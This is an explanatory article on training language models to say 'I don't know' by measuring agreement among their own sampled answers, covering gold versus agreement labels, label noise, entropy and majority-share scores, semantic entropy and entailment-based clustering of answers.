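# Training language models to say "I don't know" from agreement among their own samples

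## Two ways to decide which questions get an "I don't know"

When a large language model can't answer a factual question correctly, it will usually give a fluent wrong answer. Developers can train it to abstain instead, typically by saying something like "I don't know". For this training, they need a set of questions and must decide whether this particular model should answer or abstain on each one. They can decide with an answer key or, without one, by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree.

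Suppose someone asks two models "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" ten times each. Model A answers 1869 every time. Model B gives seven different years: 1869 three times, 1859 twice, and 1856, 1867, 1871, 1875 and 1882 once each. Even a person who has never heard of the canal could see that A's answers agree and B's don't. Going by agreement alone, that person would train A to answer the question and B to say "I don't know".

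### Some basic machinery

Ten tries can give different answers because the model draws each token, a word or part of a word, at random. At every step, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens so far (Xia, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, 2025). Drawing the next token according to those probabilities is called sampling.

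Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the model samples each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated tries give practically the same answer. At temperature 1, it samples from its own unadjusted probabilities, so less likely answers also appear. The answer at zero or very low temperature is the model's standard response.

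Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, here questions paired with the replies a developer wants. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those replies more probable. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer while processing a text. A simple classifier can use them to predict whether sampled answers would agree, without generating those answers.

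### Why every question needs a label, and every model its own

Fine-tuning needs a target reply for each question. If every target is a correct answer, the model never practices declining. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches guessing this way, because it rewards an answer even when the model never learned the fact. Using "I don't know" freely as a target doesn't solve the problem. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the model refused more as more training questions had that reply. Whoever builds the training set therefore has to decide which questions should get it.

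Whether a model knows an answer depends on the model as well as the question, so each new model needs its own labels for which questions are easy and which are hard. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, compared two models of identical design, each with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that differed only in the text they had learned from. On the test questions of TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia with reference answers, the first model got 650 questions right that the second got wrong, and the second got 826 right that the first got wrong. Labels made for the first model would therefore be wrong for the second on all 1,476 of these questions.

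### Gold labels and agreement labels

A gold answer is the answer that a dataset supplies as correct. A gold label is a training label, "answer" or "abstain", that a developer sets by comparing the model's answer with the gold answer. In the basic version by Zhang and colleagues, the model answers each training question once, and the label is "answer" if the two match and "abstain" if they don't. Cheng and colleagues sample ten responses to each question and, by default, count the question as known only if all ten are correct.

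Gold labels can take little compute, since one answer from the model per question may be enough, but they require gold answers, which can be expensive. TriviaQA already has them, but a hospital with ten thousand questions from its own staff probably does not, and would have to pay people who can answer them. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) make this cost their main argument for doing without gold answers in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*. Gold labels also require a way to decide whether a reply matches the gold answer. Cheng and colleagues check whether the gold answer appears in the response, and cite earlier work in which that check agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on part of TriviaQA.

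An agreement label is also "answer" or "abstain", but the developer sets it by how far the model's own sampled answers agree. The recipe of Tjandra and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Generate a standard response to the question at temperature 0.1.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1.0.
3. Score how widely the ten answers spread over different meanings.
4. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, make "I don't know the answer" the training target. Otherwise make the standard response the target.

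Measuring agreement doesn't require the correct answer, such as the year the canal opened, so any list of questions will work. It does require eleven generations per question, or 22,000 for the 2,000 training questions taken from each dataset. Comparing the answers adds a little more computation, though Xia and colleagues note that calls to the language model account for most of it in such methods. The sampling also has to be repeated for every new model, whereas gold labels, once paid for, work for all of them. Gold labels may therefore be the better choice for a developer who retrains often on a fixed set of questions.

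### The four cases

A question can have either agreement or correctness without the other. It makes sense to judge correctness by the standard response, because the model will learn to repeat it when the label is "answer". The Suez question can illustrate all four combinations if we add two more imaginary models. Workers began digging the canal in 1859, so that year is a plausible mistake. The gold labels here come from checking the standard response.

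| Case | What the model produces | Gold label | Agreement label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 1869 ten times | answer | answer |
| Inconsistent and right | seven different years; standard response 1869 | answer | abstain (wrong) |
| Consistent and wrong | 1859 ten times | abstain | answer (wrong) |
| Inconsistent and wrong | seven different years; standard response 1859 | abstain | abstain |

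Label noise is the share of training labels that are wrong when judged by whether the standard response is correct. For agreement labels it comes from the two middle rows:

label noise = (inconsistent and right + consistent and wrong) / all questions

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 questions by whether the model's answers are consistent. The answers are consistent and right on 500 questions, inconsistent and right on 120, consistent and wrong on 80, and inconsistent and wrong on 300. The 120 and the 80 get the wrong label, so the noise is 20% overall. It is about 14% among the 580 "answer" labels and about 29% among the 420 "abstain" labels.

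If a model is right but inconsistent, fine-tuning makes it less useful, as when model B could have given the correct year but learns to decline. If a model is consistent but wrong, the damage is worse, because fine-tuning trains it to give a false answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent only if the zero-temperature answer is wrong and all fifteen further samples mean the same thing. A developer can shift the balance between the two errors by changing the threshold. Requiring ten matching answers out of ten lets through fewer wrong answers but discards more right ones. But no threshold can separate the model that gives 1859 ten times out of ten from model A, because their scores are identical.

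Measuring this noise requires gold answers, so any faults in them affect the measurement. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of language models that carry out tasks in several steps, reports 61 cases of consistent behaviour on hard tasks. An automatic matcher scored 52 of them as wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were right answers in different wording. The other 70% or so were real consistent errors, so a better matcher would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

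The "inconsistent and right" row also may not always be a labelling mistake. Model B gave the right year in three tries out of ten. The all-ten-correct rule of Cheng and colleagues would mark its question "abstain" even though the rule uses the gold answer, on the view that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. Lucky guesses can pass for knowledge under gold scoring. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number (one with divisors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four.

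Agreement scoring has the opposite problem with the same request. A model that always answers correctly can name ten different composite numbers in ten samples, and the question is then labeled "abstain" because the samples disagree. The method suits questions with one short answer, which is a large part of why the early experiments mostly use trivia.

### The assumption underneath

Agreement labels rest on the assumption that a model's samples will agree when it has learned the answer and vary when it is guessing. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, give a reason to expect this. A model has probably seen Lionel Messi mentioned many times in its training text, so after "Lionel Messi is a" it assigns most of the probability to "footballer". After "John Smith is a" it spreads the probability over many professions. Ten samples will therefore mostly match for Messi and vary for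 Smith.

The explanation applies to common falsehoods as well as to facts that are common in the training text. If many web pages gave 1859 as the opening date, the probability would concentrate on 1859, and the samples would agree. Tan and colleagues name widespread misconceptions as one possible cause of self-consistent errors, but they leave the question open.

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) named the assumption and made it testable in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. In the most practical version of their hypothesis, a model answers a question several times, and each pair of answers gets a similarity between 0 and 1. This version holds if, by a statistical test, the mean similarity between correct answers and all the other answers is higher than the mean similarity between incorrect answers and all the others. They found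 that this pattern was common across eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and the translation of questions into database queries.

That supports a claim about averages, but a developer applies agreement labels one question at a time. Xiao and colleagues themselves warn that a difference in means over a whole dataset is a poor guide to how well such methods work on single questions. Testing each question separately also misses consistent errors, because when every sample is wrong, there is no correct answer to compare with.

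Still, the alternatives that need only one answer look weaker than agreement. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tests a model that runs on users' own devices, comparing agreement among five samples with several warning signs that take little compute. It uses TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Only agreement reliably separated right answers from wrong ones on both. Response length, for example, had an AUROC of 0.513 on the trivia questions. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) *How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports a similar gap on reasoning problems. Agreement predicted failures with a precision-recall score of about 0.78, where 1 is perfect, against 0.42 for uncertainty measured within a single answer.

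### Where the idea came from

Sampling for agreement began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 attempts per problem, and took the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. With Google's PaLM model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% for a single attempt generated without randomness to 74.4% for the vote. They also found that the share of attempts agreeing with the winning answer correlated with accuracy, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence, but they did not train a model to abstain.

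Later the same year, Kadavath and colleagues also used repeated sampling to measure what a model knows, but they checked the samples against gold answers. They drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1. A question with 20 correct and 10 incorrect answers became 20 training examples marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The model learned to use the question alone to estimate its chance of answering correctly, and it output this probability rather than a refusal. On held-out TriviaQA questions, the largest model's estimates reached an AUROC of 0.864.

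The next year Manakul and colleagues worked without the answer key, comparing a main response with 20 further samples to flag false statements after the model had written them. Zhang and colleagues then used agreement in abstention training. Besides their gold-label method, they tried R-Tuning-U, in which the model answers each question ten times at temperature 0.7 and the half of the questions whose answers vary most go into the "unsure" group. Splitting at half is crude because it marks half the questions unsure even when the model knows nine answers in ten.

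R-Tuning-U also still needed gold answers. It sorted the questions by agreement, but trained the model on the gold answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Tjandra and colleagues replaced the gold answer with the model's standard response or a plain refusal, so a developer could build the whole training set from just a list of questions and the model itself.

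## Measuring how far a model's answers agree

Ten samples often agree only partly, so a developer needs a score for how far they agree. Suppose a model answers the Suez question with 1869 six times, 1859 three times and 1867 once. Entropy measures how widely the ten answers spread. Majority share is the fraction that give the most common answer, here 1869.

### Two scores for the same ten answers

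To compute entropy, take the fraction p of samples that give each answer, multiply it by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

| Answer | Samples | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1859 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1867 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The total is 0.90 nats, where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy of ten samples ranges from 0, when all the answers match, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all of them differ. Model B, which gave seven different years, has an entropy of 1.83.

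The majority share is 6/10, or 0.6. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024), a study of how to use disagreement among sampled answers, describes the majority share as the most common way to turn repeated samples into a confidence score. More agreement means a higher share but lower entropy.

A variant compares each sample with the standard response instead of the most common answer. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) drew ten samples at temperature 0.5 and counted how many matched the answer at temperature zero. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) did the same with twenty samples at temperature 1. Ten samples need ten comparisons this way, while sorting them into groups can take up to 45, one for each pair.

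Ni and colleagues treat the result as the share of the largest group, and Xia and colleagues describe Cole and colleagues' score the same way. But the two numbers differ when the standard response isn't the most common answer. The standard response uses the most probable token at each step, which may not lead to the most probable meaning. Suppose a model gives probability 0.2 to each of three sentences that say 1869 and start with different words, 0.3 to the bare reply "1859", and 0.1 to "1867". The most probable year is 1869, with a total of 0.6, but the standard response is "1859" because its first token is more probable than the first word of any of the three sentences.

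Here the majority share would be about 0.6, and agreement with the standard response only about 0.3. The second number matters more for the label, since the developer will train the model on the standard response. The recipe of Tjandra and colleagues also misses this mismatch, because it computes entropy from the ten samples without checking which group the standard response belongs to. Such mismatches should be rare when nine or ten samples agree.

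### Counting meanings instead of strings

Entropy is useful here only if answers that mean the same thing count as one answer. R-Tuning-U, the agreement method of Zhang and colleagues, computes entropy over exact strings. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" five times and "The capital of France is Paris" five times. String entropy is 0.69, the same as for a model that splits evenly between Paris and Rome. If the model words the right answer ten different ways, string entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30. The developer would then label the question "abstain" even though every sample was right.

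Short answers largely hide this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning-U on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and the answers to both leave little room for different wordings. Even short answers can vary, though, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", an example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026). Full sentences vary much more. If the six 1869 answers use three wordings (appearing three times, twice and once) and the three 1859 answers use two (appearing twice and once), string entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.70, even though the model is no less sure of the year.

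Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to solve this. An entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, groups the samples by meaning, and the developer computes entropy over the groups. In the original version, the weight of each group comes from the probabilities that the language model assigned to the sampled texts. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a meaning is the sum over the texts that express it:

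p(meaning) = Σ p(text), over all texts with that meaning

semantic entropy = −Σ p(meaning) ln p(meaning)

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Ordinary and semantic entropy are both 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", ordinary entropy stays at 0.94 but semantic entropy falls to 0.33, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" have the same meaning and a combined probability of 0.9.

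For the Suez question, suppose the three wordings of 1869 have probabilities 0.40, 0.12 and 0.04, which add up to 0.56. The two wordings of 1859 add up to 0.16, and 1867 has 0.08. The total is 0.80 because the model could also have produced texts that weren't in the samples. Dividing each sum by 0.80 gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which have a semantic entropy of 0.80.

Long answers complicate this calculation, because a product of probabilities shrinks with every token. If each token has probability 0.9, a four-token answer has probability 0.66 and a twelve-token answer 0.28. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.9 for both. Adding the means for two such answers with the same meaning would give 1.8, which can't be a probability, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using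 semantic entropy*, rescale the sums to total 1. They note that the geometric mean has had some success in experiments but little theoretical justification.

Kuhn and colleagues also estimated the entropy as a plain average of −ln p over the groups, so a meaning that appeared once counted as much as one that appeared six times. With the rescaled Suez numbers, that average is 1.42 instead of 0.80. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) objected that a plain average is valid only if one can sample meanings directly, and a language model produces texts. They weighted each group by its estimated probability and found that this worked better. Farquhar and colleagues also weight the groups.

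The simplest version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, replaces the token probabilities with the share of samples in each group, as in the first table. They needed it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities weren't available to users at the time, and found that it performed about as well as the weighted version. Tjandra and colleagues use it for their training labels.

Grouping answers by meaning made wrong answers much easier to detect in tests on sentence-length answers. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The latter was computed from token probabilities, while R-Tuning-U counts strings, but both methods treat two wordings of the same answer as disagreement.

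### When entropy and majority share disagree

Entropy and majority share can rank the same two questions differently. Suppose ten samples split 5/5 on one question and 6/1/1/1/1 on another. The first question shows more agreement by entropy (0.69 nats against 1.23), but the second shows more by majority share (0.6 against 0.5). A developer who sets the cutoff at 1 nat of entropy would train the model to answer the first question and decline the second. With a cutoff of 0.55 on majority share, the model would be trained to decline the first and answer the second.

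Majority share is a better guide than entropy to whether the standard response is right, as long as that response belongs to the largest group. If an answer's share of the samples is roughly its chance of being correct, the standard response has a 50% chance of being right on the first question and a 60% chance on the second. That 60% stays the same however the other four samples on the second question divide, but entropy would fall from 1.23 to 0.67 if those four all gave the same answer.

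*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) gives a theoretical basis for this choice. It derives uncertainty measures from scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts. The logarithmic score depends on the probability given to the correct answer and leads to entropy as the measure. The zero-one score depends only on the most likely answer and leads to that answer's probability. The second measure fits abstention training, where the developer has a single answer to accept or reject. The derivation concerns the probability of a single text, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists as maximum sequence probability. Majority share applies the same idea to meanings.

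An answer's share only roughly matches its chance of being correct. Cole and colleagues sorted questions into ten bins by how often sampled answers from Google's PaLM agreed with its standard response, then compared average agreement with accuracy in each bin. The average gap was 0.052 on TriviaQA and 0.103 on clearly worded questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Ni and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was generally overconfident on TriviaQA, although agreement and accuracy were highly correlated. A share of 0.6 may therefore mean less than a 60% chance of being correct, but answers with higher shares still tend to be correct more often.

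There is less experimental evidence on which score ranks questions better. Cole and colleagues tested both agreement with the standard response and a count of distinct answers. The count would rank the two questions in the example above the same way entropy does, because the 5/5 question has two distinct answers and the other has five. Agreement did slightly better than the count, with an AUROC of 0.844 against 0.829 on TriviaQA and 0.830 against 0.814 on Natural Questions. They didn't test entropy itself, and a wide spread among the minority answers might still be a sign of guessing. The probability of a single answer did best on Natural Questions, at 0.843, so sampling may add little when questions are clear and answers are short.

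The choice of score also matters less when the cutoff is strict. With ten samples, both scores rank a 9/1 split above every split with more dissent. They first differ in how they order 8/1/1 and 7/3, because 8/1/1 has the larger majority but also the higher entropy (0.64, compared with 0.61). A developer who allows at most one dissenting sample in ten will therefore get the same labels from either score.

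### Why the samples disagree

Once the samples are grouped, the count-based scores depend only on the size of each group, so two questions with the same split get the same score. The samples may split because the model doesn't know the answer, because the question has several readings, or because several answers are correct. Each of these causes can produce a wrong label, as three invented sets of samples show with a cutoff of 1 nat.

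| Cause | Question | Ten samples | Entropy | Label | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Is Lake Ladoga deeper than Lake Onega? | yes 5, no 5 | 0.69 | answer | the model is guessing |
| Ambiguity | Where does the new Fallout game take place? | Appalachia 5, Boston 3, Las Vegas 2 | 1.03 | abstain | the model knows where each game takes place |
| Several correct answers | Name a country that borders Switzerland. | France 4, Germany 3, Italy 2, Austria 1 | 1.28 | abstain | every sample is right |

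When the model doesn't know the answer, the question usually gets the right label, but a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so its entropy can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. With any higher cutoff, the developer would train the model to answer every such question, even when it is only guessing. Majority share handles this case better, because 0.5 is a low share for any question. It doesn't help with the other two rows, where the share is 0.5 and 0.4.

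The Fallout question comes from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions that Cole and colleagues used. "New" might mean any of several games in the series. They write the probability of an answer as a sum over the possible readings:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | reading) × P(reading | question)

In the table, the model's answer is certain once the reading is fixed, so all the disagreement comes from the choice of reading. Withholding an answer may still be sensible, because the user could have meant a different game. But "I don't know the answer" is then the wrong reply, and it would be better to ask which game the user means. Fine-tuning on the "abstain" label would teach the model to say "I don't know" about answers it has learned.

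Ambiguity could affect many training labels. Cole and colleagues cite a finding that more than half the questions in the open version of Natural Questions are underspecified, and Tjandra and colleagues took one of their four training sets from Natural Questions. Finding the ambiguous questions automatically is hard. The best method that Cole and colleagues tried was right on 58% of the questions in a set where 53% were ambiguous, so labelling every question "ambiguous" would have done nearly as well.

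The Switzerland question gets the wrong label for the same reason as the request for a composite number. A developer can remove such requests from the training set or reword them so that only one answer fits.

Researchers often call uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from the question or the data aleatoric. Semantic entropy doesn't isolate the epistemic kind, even though developers use it to find gaps in knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues say their analysis doesn't separate the two kinds. Aichberger and colleagues show that semantic entropy is formally the aleatoric part of a model's total uncertainty, because it measures only the spread of one model's answers. Measuring the epistemic part would require comparing the model with others that could also explain the training data, which is very hard for models with billions of parameters.

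### Giving partial credit for similar answers

Grouping treats any two answers as either the same or completely different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that "apple" is closer to "granny smith" than to "house". They score the similarity of every pair of answers and put the scores in a matrix, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. They then compute entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues λ, which show how the answers spread once the calculation has allowed for their similarity:

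kernel language entropy = −Σ λ ln λ

For the same 5/5 split, with similarity 1 within each group and s between the groups, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, plus zeros. If the two answers are unrelated, s is 0 and the score is 0.69, the same as semantic entropy. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score falls to 0.33, the same as for a 9/1 split between unrelated answers.

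Nikitin and colleagues prove that their measure generalises semantic entropy and report improved results across 60 combinations of models and tasks. The measure adds almost no computation compared with generating and comparing the samples. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies a similar idea to the candidate tokens within an answer, to separate lack of knowledge from harmless variation.

Partial credit can also harm abstention labels. Two answers may be closely related even though only one is correct, and the similarity Nikitin and colleagues mean can extend even to opposites. If a model's samples are split between 1868 and 1869, a high similarity between the two years would lower the uncertainty score without making the standard response more likely to be right. The measure suits questions where a near answer is good enough.

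## Grouping answers by meaning, and the labels that wrong grouping spoils

Entropy and majority share depend on sorting the samples into clusters by meaning, so a sorting mistake can change a question's label even when the samples are fine. The usual procedure, from Kuhn and colleagues, puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other.

### Clustering step by step

For each question, a program does the following:

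1. Attach the question to every answer. On its own, "Paris" doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", because it only names a city. As replies to "What is the capital of France?", the two say the same thing.
2. Open a cluster with the first answer.
3. Compare the next answer with one representative of each existing cluster, for example its first member. Ask the entailment model whether the representative entails the answer, then whether the answer entails the representative.
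4. If both replies are yes, add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster accepts it, open a new one.
5. Repeat until every answer has a cluster, then compute entropy or majority share from the cluster sizes.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) uses this version with one representative per cluster. Tjandra and colleagues print a short clustering program, but developers shouldn't copy it unchanged, because it stops with an error and its inner loop can move an answer out of a cluster it has already joined.

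The entailment model can be a small classifier or a general language model. DeBERTa, the usual classifier, is a language model trained on pairs of sentences to choose between "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". Tjandra and colleagues used it for one set of labels. They made another set by giving the question, the two answers and a few worked examples to Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and asking it for one of the same three words.

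One of those examples shows why the test has to run in both directions. The question is whom Simple Simon met on his way to the fair. "He met a pie-man" doesn't entail "He met the following: a pie-man, a horse, a cow, and a fox", but the longer answer entails the shorter one. A one-way test could group the two answers together, depending on which came first.

### Why the order of the answers can matter

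If two answers each mean the same as a third, they also mean the same as each other, so with a perfect entailment model the order of the answers would not affect the grouping. But real models classify each pair separately, and their results can be inconsistent.

Suppose ten samples say when a service began: four say "1998", three say "October 1998" and three say "1 October 1998". The entailment model accepts "October 1998" as equivalent to either of the others but rejects the pair "1998" and "1 October 1998". If the program compares each new answer with a cluster's first member, the result depends on which answer came first:

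| First answer | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | all ten together | 0 |
| 1998 | seven and three | 0.61 |
| 1 October 1998 | six and four | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the same ten samples would produce the label "answer" in one order and "abstain" in the other two.

The program could instead add a new answer to a cluster if it matches any member. "1 October 1998" could then join "1998" through "October 1998". The result still depends on the order of the answers, because "1998" and "1 October 1998" may already be in separate clusters when the program reaches "October 1998". Merging clusters whenever any of their members match would remove this dependence, but a single wrong match could then combine two large clusters.

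In another worked example from Tjandra and colleagues, the question asks which state contains the most northerly part of mainland Australia, and one answer is "It is in Queensland, in Western Australia". The prompt labels this answer as entailing "Queensland". A lenient model might also label the reverse as entailment, and do so in both directions for "Western Australia". The confused answer would then link the "Queensland" and "Western Australia" clusters, which contradict each other. Requiring an answer to match every member of a cluster prevents such chains, but it splits up more paraphrases and takes more calls to the entailment model.

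### Splits and merges spoil different labels

A split error puts equivalent answers in different clusters. If a model gives ten equivalent answers and the program splits them six to four, the entropy is 0.67 instead of 0. With a threshold of 0.5, a developer would train the model to say "I don't know" to a question it answers consistently.

A merge error puts different answers in one cluster. If five samples give 1912 and five give 1913, the entropy should be 0.69, but a program that treats the two years as equivalent returns 0. The question then gets the label "answer", and the training target is whichever year the standard response contains.

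Not every clustering error makes the label worse. If the model repeats a wrong answer in ten wordings, a split produces the correct label, "abstain", by accident. A merge can likewise rescue a question on which the samples vary but the standard response is right. The earlier example of 1,000 questions shows how these effects add up. Suppose clustering errors flip the label on 10% of each group:

| Group (number of questions) | Labels flipped | Change in wrong labels |
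|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right (500) | 50 | +50 |
| Consistent and wrong (80) | 8 | −8 |
| Inconsistent and right (120) | 12 | −12 |
| Inconsistent and wrong (300) | 30 | +30 |

The number of wrong labels rises from 200 to 260, so label noise rises from 20% to 26%. Noise rises from about 14% to 18% among the "answer" labels and from about 29% to 36% among the "abstain" labels.

Raising the threshold can offset some splitting, but only if the splitting raises entropy by a similar amount on all questions. Usually it doesn't, because the wording of answers varies more on some questions than on others. A threshold high enough to keep a question with ten long paraphrases from being labeled "I don't know" would also keep that label off questions on which the model gives several different short answers.

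### Names, dates, lists and detail

Some kinds of answers are harder to group than others. In each row below, the first two answers belong together and the third doesn't.

| Kind | Question | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Who was US president in 1990? | George Bush; George H. W. Bush | George W. Bush |
| Date | When did the ship sink? | 1912; in April 1912 | 1913 |
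| List | Which countries make up the G7? | all seven; all seven in another order | six of the seven |
| Detail | What is the target of sotorasib? | KRAS G12C; the G12C mutant of KRAS | KRAS G12D |

The last row adapts an example from Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gave the right answer, G12C, and sometimes G12D. The two answers differ by one letter, so a method that groups answers by general similarity could easily merge them. It could also separate two names for the same person or protein, because the names can look very different. Recognising that they match takes knowledge of the subject as well as the language.

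Dates caused a split error in experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. They asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. The listed samples gave "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The reference answer was 1998, but their program put the year and the full date in separate groups and marked the answer as a likely invention. Ordinary entropy got this case right. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the difference between a year and an exact date would matter in other contexts, so no fixed rule will suit every question.

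A strict two-way test always has this difficulty with extra detail, because the full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date. Grading is usually more lenient. Vashurin and colleagues, for example, told their grading model to accept "harmless extra detail", while their clustering required entailment in both directions. Under these rules, a grader would mark both forms of the BSkyB date correct, but the clustering program could treat them as disagreement. If a language model does the clustering, the developer can write the same tolerance into its prompt.

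How to group partial lists is less clear. If a model names six of the G7 countries and omits a different one each time, two-way entailment puts every list in its own cluster. The correctness of the resulting "abstain" label depends on whether an incomplete list would satisfy the user. Treating all the lists as equivalent would hide that the model never gave a complete answer.

Cutting off long answers can also produce merges. In some of their runs, Vashurin and colleagues limited each pair of answers to 100 tokens. Most short factual replies fit within that limit, but if two long answers differ only near the end, the entailment model may not receive the part that differs.

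### A weak entailment model can make training harmful

Tjandra and colleagues tested what the choice of entailment model does to the finished product. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on labels from DeBERTa and, separately, on labels from Llama-3-70B. They then measured how far each trained model was from ideal behaviour:

distance = √[(wrong² + (total − correct)²) / (2 × total²)]

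For a model that never declines, the distance equals its error rate, so it is 0 if every answer is correct and 1 if every answer is wrong. A model that declines every question gets 0.71.

These distances are for sentence-length answers to new questions from the datasets used in training. BioASQ contains life-science questions. SQuAD contains questions written about Wikipedia passages, which the model had to answer without seeing the passages. The mixed set combines TriviaQA, BioASQ and Natural Questions.

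| Dataset | No training | DeBERTa labels | Llama-3-70B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.187 |
| BioASQ | 0.354 | 0.438 | 0.353 |
| Natural Questions | 0.426 | 0.440 | 0.418 |
| SQuAD | 0.588 | 0.555 | 0.543 |
| Mixed | 0.328 | 0.421 | 0.319 |
| Average | 0.380 | 0.411 | 0.364 |

On average, training with DeBERTa's labels made the model worse, while training with Llama-3-70B's labels improved it. DeBERTa's labels helped on SQuAD, but most of their harm came from BioASQ and the mixed set, which includes BioASQ questions. More than half of the gain from Llama-3-70B's labels came from SQuAD, and almost none came from BioASQ.

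Judging by the distances, DeBERTa's main problem was probably splitting up answers that meant the same thing. A program that merged all the answers to each question would label every question "answer" and train the model to repeat its own standard responses, which should leave it about where it started. Instead, the model ended up much further from the ideal, probably because it learned to decline questions it had been answering correctly. But Tjandra and colleagues didn't measure the clustering errors directly, and some of the harm may have come from the training itself, since even gold labels made the model worse on BioASQ, with a distance of 0.377.

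The choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference either. For each entailment model, they tried nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25 and kept the one with the lowest distance. With ten samples, the entropy exceeds 2.25 only when every sample has its own cluster. If DeBERTa had only raised all the scores by a similar amount, one of the higher thresholds should have corrected for most of it.

When the model answered in a few words instead of sentences, the average distance was almost the same with DeBERTa (0.427) as with Llama-3-70B (0.428). Both were better than the untrained model's 0.467. Wording varies less in short answers, so when a short answer is enough for the task, asking for one may help as much as using a larger entailment model.

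### How often clustering goes wrong

Measuring a clustering program's accuracy directly requires clusters made by a person. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, built a set of 131 questions with several correct answers each, such as "Name a continent on Earth". They generated 100 responses to each question with GPT-4o-mini, and one annotator grouped the responses by meaning. For each pair of responses, they then checked whether a clustering program agreed with the annotator on whether the two belonged together.

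Two-way entailment agreed with the annotator on 80% to 89% of pairs, depending on the entailment model and the subset of questions. A newer version of DeBERTa did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini, even though it didn't receive the questions. So a general language model isn't always the better choice, and the result of Tjandra and colleagues may not carry over to other kinds of answers. McCabe and colleagues used only one annotator and only questions that call for one or a few words, and Tjandra and colleagues tested only one model's answers.

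Pair agreement is also a poor guide to the number of spoiled labels. If ten answers mean the same and the program splits off one of them, it gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, so agreement is 80%. The entropy is only 0.33, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the label doesn't change. But an average of 80% could also come from a program that groups answers perfectly for most questions and very badly for a few, and those few would get wrong labels. The figure also counts splits and merges together, although splits raise the entropy and merges lower it.

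### Other ways to group answers

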